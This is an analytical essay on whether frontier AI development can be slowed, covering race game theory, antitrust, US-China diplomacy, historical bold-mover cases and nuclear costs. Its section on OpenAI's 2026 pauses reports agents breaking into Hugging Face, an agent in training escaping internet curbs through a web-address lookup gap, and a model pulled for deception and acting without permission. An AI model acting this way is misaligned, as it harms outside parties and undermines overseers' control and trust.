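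ChinaTalk examines two milder policies. The first limits what companies can use, such as compute or AI that does AI research. The United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute brings one step, a company that gives up half its compute loses only about a third of a step. The second policy makes companies hold finished models for longer before release. Chinese developers would then also wait longer for new models to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. However, this policy would delay the wide use of a capability without much changing when it is first developed.

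Months may be a poor measure of the American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on compute, and thinks the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more of the research, more compute means more artificial researchers running more experiments, so a country with a large compute advantage could slow down and still have the means to speed up again. Parrack considers two threats to this advantage: American controls on chip exports could fail, and China might pool its chips while American companies can't. If three American companies shared their country's compute equally and China put all of its own into one project, each company would have only three times as much compute as the Chinese project.

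Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that any of this would provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Parrack and ChinaTalk may be right that the United States has room to slow down for some months, but that may not be long enough to make the risks very small.

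### The race as a game

Whether developers will pause together depends on whether each would still want to race if the others paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need an outside authority to punish whoever races, while those in an assurance game may need only good reasons to trust each other.

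The risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer, and its rival faces the same ones. In the lower half, any race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

| One developer's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No danger: slow | 3 | 1 |
| No danger: race | 4 | 2 |
| 50% danger: slow | 3 | 0.5 |
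| 50% danger: race | 2 | 1 |

Without danger, racing pays more in both columns, so both developers race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. With the danger, racing is worth only 2 against a rival that slows, so slowing is better. It is still better to race against a rival that races. If *d* is the chance of disaster, the switch happens when

$$4(1-d) < 3$$

which means when *d* is above a quarter. At 50% danger, slowing is the better bet for a developer that sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will slow too.

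Grace's objection to talk of an arms race takes this reasoning further. If a kind of AI would very probably destroy the world when switched on, she argues, it is worth nothing to the people who build it, and no deep economic force pushes them to build it. In the table, the winner of the race gets zero when *d* = 1. She also thinks that people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that holds everyone back from something they badly want. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, for example, because almost everyone can see that there is no point in it, and hardly anyone does it.

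This seems sound as a claim about incentives, but each developer acts on its own estimate of *d*. One that puts the chance of disaster at 10% values winning at 3.6, which is still more than 3, and its rival's fear makes the race easier to win. Eating sand is also bad from the first mouthful, whereas most new AI models have been useful, and no developer knows beforehand which model it will regret building. Grace's argument works best where people already agree about the danger. It gives anyone who wants restraint a good reason to produce evidence about the risks, because evidence can change developers' estimates of *d* and therefore their incentives.

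### Mutually assured deregulation

In international politics, people often use the replacement argument to oppose rules of any kind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a country can keep the lead it gains, that rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

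Abiri rejects all three arguments. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and he argues that such a brief advantage isn't worth giving up lasting safety. On the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. On the third, he thinks deregulation would spread tools for information warfare and biological weapons and eventually lead countries to deploy AI that nobody can control, so each country's attempt to get ahead would make every country more vulnerable.

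The best reply is that a short lead can still be decisive. If the first country to automate AI research gains an advantage it never loses, it needs to be ahead only at that moment, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. A short lead also means that *g* is small, which makes unilateral restraint less effective, so the fact Abiri uses against racing also counts against pausing. The fall from nine to two per cent is also hard to convert into months, because good systems' scores tend to bunch together near the top of a test.

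Abiri answers the first part of the reply by arguing that a country that wins by deploying a system it can't control has not made itself safer, which applies Grace's point to states. His claim that fear of China doesn't justify abandoning rules altogether is convincing, because many rules, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would barely delay a frontier developer. But it doesn't follow that one country can slow its frontier development by a year and keep its lead.

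### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training while its closest rival carried on. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which models attempt tasks and score higher when they succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the pause. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model, Astra, seemed capable of very serious cyberattacks. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to check how the model behaved.

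Four days before that announcement, according to Axios, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. So the leading rival did not slow down. But Anthropic had the more cautious reputation of the two, which doesn't fit the picture of a reckless developer overtaking a careful one. Both companies were already giving some models to selected partners first and delaying others, though Axios observed that neither was stopping.

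The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes how an agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, and tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company let its own teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October.

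On 22 September, two days into the second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its first release since Amodei had called for slower progress. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it "the new leading model". Outside evaluators had tested the model before its release, so Anthropic must have built it before OpenAI paused, and the release doesn't show that Anthropic stepped in to take OpenAI's place. OpenAI was also still selling new models, so customers saw no sign of the pause that week. *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra, within hours of Opus 5.5.

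The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. They may have delayed the frontier by up to that long if OpenAI was more than 25 days ahead of everyone else, but they probably had no effect on it if OpenAI was behind. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was ahead, because the most capable models at both companies were unreleased. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the replacement argument, and even a large effect on a rival's pace would be hard to see in less than a month.

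OpenAI's lasting changes may matter more. It now monitors far more of its training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In the autumn it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases, and reports that the company trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI made these changes while competing hard, and they affect the direction of its development as well as the timing.

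The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the cancellation left Anthropic far enough ahead to hold back its own top models for a while. He suggested doing so unannounced because of the legal risk. By December, both Anthropic and Astra's developer were selling newer flagship models.

### A request for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only for the means to slow down later. It calls for an international effort because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

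OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent, which matters because a joint pause can last only as long as its participants' lead over the best company outside it. Musk did, however, support Amodei's proposal in September.

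Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that anyone would give up a lead. It would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in an assurance game because each company would learn that its rivals might slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. He wanted it to be common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the means to do it before the government got involved.

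Critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies build, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that costly rules would stifle new companies and protect established ones. Both critics are concerned with who would benefit and who should decide, but neither suggests that a joint slowdown would fail to slow AI. The cartel objection in fact assumes that companies acting together could restrict development.

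### Competition law

But cartels are illegal, which makes it harder for companies to trust each other. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

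The suit may well fail, since several people can publicly agree with an essay without making a deal. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to the kind of promise an assurance game requires. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

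A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that don't want to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports. An agreement on safety standards is easier to defend in court than an agreement on how fast to develop AI, though demanding standards can slow development just as much.

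### Washington and Beijing

The two governments trust each other much less. David Sacks says that China has "already rejected" slowing the most advanced AI, and that nobody could verify its compliance if it agreed, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A country that can't see what its rival is doing has little reason to think that the rival is slowing down. In September, three US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of copying through "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which China called groundless, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports.

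Chinese leaders suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. Alberto Romero quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The suspicion predates the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

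Yet Chinese officials now recognise many of the same dangers. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao writes that a Chinese framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments among the risks. The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. They let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they don't provide for outside evaluators to work inside a developer on an ongoing basis. China has therefore accepted some of the arguments for caution but has not agreed to slow frontier development.

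The two governments have also made small agreements. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a regular dialogue on AI and proposed that each side notify the other of incidents that threaten national security. Within a week they agreed to set up a direct channel for such incidents, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). A warning about an escaped model does not slow anyone down, but it could change incentives a little, because each government would learn about the other's accidents and might raise its own estimate of the danger.

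Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to advance when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could accept all four and develop AI as fast as before. But if the United States and China ever agreed to slow down, each would need independent checks to find out whether the other had kept its word.

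## What bold developers have and have not decided

When most developers are holding back and one goes ahead, the others have to decide whether to follow. Boldness here means acting before regulators have given permission, experts agree that the step is wise, or anyone has shown that it is safe. It concerns the order of events rather than speed, so a careful developer can still work fast and then wait for its test results. Boldness is also different from skill. According to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Google already had an unreleased chatbot at least as good as ChatGPT when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

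Bold developers go first by definition. The claim to test is that whoever goes first sets defaults that everyone else, including regulators, must accept. If this is true, others will change course in response and be unable to change back.

### The chatbot that Google kept to itself

By early 2021 two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, were pushing the company to release a chatbot that could debate philosophy and make up puns. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the chatbot used more powerful technology than anything else available, that management stalled and that both men quit. In May 2022 Google showed a limited version of its chatbot technology, LaMDA, in an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen.

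OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within days. At a later meeting, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Newsio (2022), which republished CNBC's account of the meeting, adds that Dean worried about bias, toxicity and made-up answers, and joked that a chatbot that wasn't sure of something might say elephants lay the largest eggs.

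Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Big Technology that Google was also thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. So an earlier bold release had made Google more cautious, the opposite of what the claim implies.

Google also had a commercial reason for caution. That December, Grant and Metz pointed out in The New York Times that advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and that people who get a complete answer have little reason to click on an advertisement. Outsiders can't tell how much of Google's restraint came from concern for users and how much from concern for its business. But a company with a much less famous name and no search advertising to lose was more likely to go first.

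Google then changed course quickly. Its managers declared a "code red" and moved staff from research and the Trust and Safety department onto new AI products. Deccan Herald reports that Pichai brought in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review the strategy, and that the company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. On 6 February Pichai announced a test of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). Google began admitting the public from a waiting list on 21 March.

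Google also accepted more risk. Khaleej Times describes a fast-track "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would take. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a chatbot inside the search engine. For other products, Google would try to curb hate, toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. A small company had changed the safety standards of a much larger one in a few weeks, without any change in the law. This is the episode's best evidence for the claim, and it concerns the direction of development as well as its timing.

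### How many months ChatGPT gained

Google announced Bard 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which shows how fast Google reacted. The effect of OpenAI's boldness depends on when people would have got a similar chatbot if OpenAI had been more cautious.

In October 2025, Pichai said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. If he meant three to six months after ChatGPT, Google would have launched between the end of February and the end of May 2023. ChatGPT would then have brought chatbots into wide use three to six months sooner, but changed Google's own launch date by about two months at most, and perhaps not at all.

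Pichai has an obvious reason to say Google was nearly ready, but the evidence from the time suggests a longer wait. Dean told staff in December 2022 that the technology wasn't good enough for a broad release. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, senior executives reviewed the products they expected to show in May. These included an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, which looks more like another small trial than a chatbot for everyone. In an interview that PPC Land summarised in April 2026, Pichai said the LaMDA he saw inside the company was "a lot more toxic" than the public version, and that Google had a higher bar for quality.

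But other companies might not have waited for Google. Anthropic had also built a chatbot in 2022 and held it back. By January 2023 the start-ups You.com and Perplexity were offering search engines with a chat interface, though ChatGPT's success may have encouraged them. This is consistent with a rough estimate that ChatGPT's release brought forward the wide use of chatbots by three months to a year. The estimate doesn't apply to the technology itself, which already existed.

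The release also affected development, though its effect there is harder to estimate. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Google merged its two main AI laboratories and began work on Gemini, the family of models it sells today. More money and a clearer target presumably made later models arrive sooner.

ChatGPT became a default because users liked it, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected. Pichai remembers "a little bit of a buried launch" in Thanksgiving week, and less than two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Going first also didn't settle who would lead, since Pichai says outsiders recognised in 2025 that Google's models had reached the frontier. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that leading developers have also become less inclined to release first and fix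 later.

### Growing too big to ban

OpenAI broke no rules by releasing ChatGPT, because hardly any applied. Uber was bolder, and *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses it as the main example of a business for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company enters a market where the law is unclear or unfavorable, grows before officials can react, and then mobilizes its customers politically.

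Most American cities required a licence for taxis and issued very few. Uber started anyway, and reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, its first city. It sometimes cut fares so far that it was paying part of the passenger's bill. This was expensive, but it brought in riders who would complain if a politician took the service away.

When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to cease operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. When Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth in New York in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000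 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman explain why the method worked for Uber and when it should work for others. Some of the conditions concern the business, which has to be able to add users quickly and cheaply, contact them easily, and appeal both to rich people, whose views influence policy most, and to poorer people with sympathetic stories. Uber had well-paid passengers who wanted a ride home and drivers who needed the income.

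Other conditions concern the law. Companies can treat fines as a cost, and Uber paid its drivers' fines in Paris, but the threat of prison deters executives. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business carries a prison sentence in some American states, and mobile payment companies have been noticeably more careful to obey the law. Local law is also easier to change than national law. A company can choose which cities to fight in and still prosper if it loses some of them, and it needs less money to influence local politics. Candidates for mayor of New York had raised about $35 million two months before the 2013 election, whereas spending on the 2012 federal elections came to about $7 billion.

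Elected officials respond to angry customers more than judges do. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, both had plenty of users, but they lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, only a year after it began lobbying hard, but it needed its largest competitor to switch sides.

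New York had to accept Uber, but it could still change the terms on which the company operated. The city had gone from about 12,000 taxi licences to about 13,000 in 75 years, and Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. No mayor could easily have reversed that. But in 2018, three years after de Blasio had backed down, the city capped the number of new licences for ride-hailing cars.

A bold company's victory may not help anyone else, either. Tesla persuaded New Jersey to let it sell electric cars directly to the public, though state law had reserved car sales for independent dealers. The new law allows up to four Tesla dealerships and is so narrow that essentially no other manufacturer qualifies. Barry and Pollman also warn that popular support is a poor guide when the people who are harmed live elsewhere, or when customers don't understand what they are risking. Uber often pushed for less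 insurance and weaker background checks than regulators wanted.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. He acted without valid permission, against the prevailing view of scientists and long before anyone had shown that the procedure was safe. The editing also had little medical purpose, because doctors already had reliable ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child.

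He Jiankui's decision to implant edited embryos did not set a default for other clinics. Scientists around the world condemned him, and some called for a moratorium. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but Russia's health ministry called the plan premature and no birth followed.

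Nobody can undo what He Jiankui did to the twins, or to a third child born in 2019, but he failed to make editing embryos normal. An irreversible act sets a default only if other people copy it or have to live with its consequences. His example may not deter others forever, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025. Even so, he seems to have delayed the technology he wanted to introduce, much as public alarm delayed human cloning.

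### Cruise and Waymo

Two driverless taxi companies in San Francisco can be compared more closely because they offered almost the same service. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, won permission to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not get it until August 2023. Cruise was bold in adding cars and cities before it had shown that its cars could cope, while San Francisco's fire department was complaining that driverless cars got in the way of its engines.

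On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said the cars were unsafe and that the company had not at first told them about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

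Waymo kept its permits, and by the end of 2025 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. In December 2025 it recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but regulators let it keep operating. Pichai said in April 2026 that he takes a Waymo to work whenever he can, and that in hindsight he would have invested in it faster. More money could have sped up Waymo's progress without the company taking more risks.

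Boldness may not fully explain why Cruise failed. A more candid company might have kept its permits after the same accident, and a more patient owner might have paid for a second attempt. But Cruise's fourteen-month lead in San Francisco gave it no lasting advantage, and its accident left regulators and the public more suspicious of the whole industry.

With driverless cars, Uber used the method that had worked so well with taxis. In December 2016 it put them on San Francisco's streets without the required state permit. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Arizona suspended the tests, and Uber sold its driverless-car business in 2020. Uber's attitude to permission was much the same in both businesses, so other differences must explain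 why the results differed.

### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021 to sell the kind of product Google had refused to release. Users could talk to invented characters, and investors later valued the company at $1 billion. Google rehired both founders in 2024 as part of a deal to license the company's technology.

Soon after that deal, parents began to sue, alleging that the company's chatbots had contributed to suicide and self-harm among teenagers. Character.AI settled five cases in 2026 and stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). Pennsylvania sued as well, over a chatbot that produced a fake medical licence.

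On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million. Abraham (2026), in *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, reports estimated liabilities of $50 million to $100 million. Other buyers could outbid Disney, and the company said it would wind the platform down if nobody wanted to keep running it.

The lawsuits probably helped ruin the company, but nobody has shown that they were the main cause. In TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026), the company's chief executive blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and "operational" could cover almost anything. NDTV Profit's *How A $1 Billion 'Emotional AI' Startup Collapsed in Just Three Years* (2026) rightly notes that the filing alone doesn't explain the company's finances. The founders,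 meanwhile, had good jobs at Google. Barry and Pollman's point about prison applies here, because bankruptcy punishes a company and its remaining investors more than the people who took the risk.

### Victims, allies and off switches

The table compares the five main cases on the features that seem most likely to explain how they turned out.

| Case | Who was at risk | How visible the harm was | Users as allies | Could officials switch it off? |
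|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's taxis | Taxi owners, some passengers | Scattered, and often blamed on individual drivers | Many, and well organised | Yes, at a political price |
| ChatGPT at launch | Users who trusted wrong answers | Low | Many, though nobody had to organise them | Yes, one country at a time |
| He's embryos | Children who could not consent | World news within days | Almost none | Yes, by closing the laboratory |
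| Cruise | Pedestrians and other drivers | One victim, recorded on video | Few | Yes, by suspending a permit |
| Character.AI | Teenagers | Named victims in court papers | Many, but of little use in court | Partly, though lawsuits did more |

The legal power to shut a company down can't fully explain what happens to it. Cities had the power to stop Uber and mostly didn't use it, while Character.AI went bankrupt without any regulator shutting it down. Italy did block ChatGPT over privacy in spring 2023, but let it return about a month later after OpenAI made some changes.

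Visible harm to an identifiable person fits the cases better. Uber's drivers sometimes crashed or assaulted passengers, but people could blame the driver. When a self-driving Uber killed Herzberg, much more of the blame fell on the company, and few satisfied riders could defend it. This comparison is more informative than the others because it involves the same company, although the technology and the officials differed. Five hand-picked cases can't establish which feature matters most. The sample also favours dramatic outcomes, because start-ups that regulators stop early rarely become famous.

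### Boldness at the frontier

A chatbot already on the market has nearly every feature that Barry and Pollman look for. Its developer can add users quickly, talks to them every day and serves both rich and poor. A government that tried to withdraw a popular chatbot would face the kind of opposition de Blasio faced, on a much larger scale. Rules that change the product but leave it available, such as Italy's demands, are much easier to impose. National law may also restrain frontier developers less than it restrained Napster, because they can afford to lobby in Washington, which few start-ups could.

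Nobody outside the company uses an unreleased model, so limiting its training or internal use takes nothing away from voters. Its developers need other allies, and they can find them in government among people who want to beat China. The harm is usually hidden until something goes wrong, and then it can look more like Cruise's accident than like Uber's taxis. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that had not agreed to take part in the test, and OpenAI then paused some of its training without a regulator's order.

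Bold developers have the most lasting influence when they publish a model's weights. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, needed other clinics to repeat his work before it could become normal, and they refused. A developer that publishes weights doesn't need others to cooperate, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Regulators can punish the company and restrict some uses, but they have to plan for the model remaining available. They have more control over models that exceed the published one's capability, because training those still requires a developer with enough chips, and regulators can find the chips.

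## Technologies that fear and caution slowed or stopped

Regulators can find a nuclear power station even more easily than a data centre full of chips, and nobody can copy one for free. Researchers have also measured the slowdown of nuclear power more carefully than that of any other technology discussed here. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on the projects they cancelled, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

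### Why American reactors became so expensive

Building the plant accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. Analysts compare plants by their "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. These figures come from *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a review of the evidence by the think tank IFP.

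Safety rules multiplied during those ten years. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* notes that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to plants that were already half built, so crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers who found two parts in each other's way had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and work elsewhere for days or weeks until a new drawing arrived. This happened thousands of times. IFP cites a 1980 study that found workers at nuclear sites lost or wasted nearly 75% of their hours.

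In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators tightened the rules again. Pielke reports that reactors under construction at the time typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

### How much of the rise came from safety rules

According to a 1980 estimate cited by IFP, new regulation raised the cost of a nuclear plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. That would raise $1,000 per kilowatt to $2,760, still well short of $9,000. Some of the remaining increase came from rules that followed Three Mile Island, and some had nothing to do with safety.

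Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, traced 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Indirect costs include work done to satisfy regulators but also work caused by disorganization, so the 72% is not the share due to regulation. However, the compilers of the government database behind the figure blamed most of the rise in capital costs on "accountability type requirements" such as reviews, inspections and tests, according to *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026).

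Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with the work, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign, some of it for safety. They attribute the rest to crews performing worse for other reasons, such as missing tools and low morale. Direct spending on the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the study doesn't support applying the first 30% to the whole plant, as IFP does.

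Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, think that people blame regulation for too much. They point out that utilities made 40% of their reactor cancellations before 1979. Electricity demand grew by 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3%. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20%. Companies had also rushed to build larger reactors before learning from the smaller ones, and sometimes started work with as little as 10% of the design complete.

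These causes explain the cancellations better than they explain the costs. Overnight costs exclude interest, so high interest rates can't directly explain their ninefold rise. The cancellations before 1979 don't show that regulation was unimportant, because most of the growth in the number of guides also came before that year's accident. Unfinished designs are a better alternative explanation, since they would have led to expensive changes under any regulator.

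*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants didn't. If high wages or poor management had been the whole explanation, coal plants should have cost more there too. This is only a correlation, but together with the 1980 estimate it suggests that safety rules and local opposition more than doubled the cost of an American reactor. Weak demand would have reduced reactor orders anyway.

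Some of the rules were overdue. Designers hadn't considered earthquakes until a company proposed building a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, close to California's San Andreas fault.

### What France did differently

France had few fossil fuels, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. It announced the plan without a public or parliamentary debate. Large protests achieved much less than those in other countries, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

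In France, a single state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors in only three sizes, whereas American utilities ordered customised plants from several competing manufacturers. French rules were also stable. Even so, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that real costs rose substantially. The size of the rise is disputed. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) calculated an average increase of 3.76% a year from national audit office figures, compared with 8.97% using Grubler's estimates. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the auditors left out €10 billion of construction-related costs.

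According to *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), nuclear costs at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s and rose about tenfold in the United States. If American costs would have doubled even under stable rules, the remaining factor of about five would be due to regulation, the fragmented industry and everything else peculiar to the United States. This estimate is crude because exchange rates and inflation make costs in different countries hard to compare, but it suggests that rising costs were partly a matter of choice.

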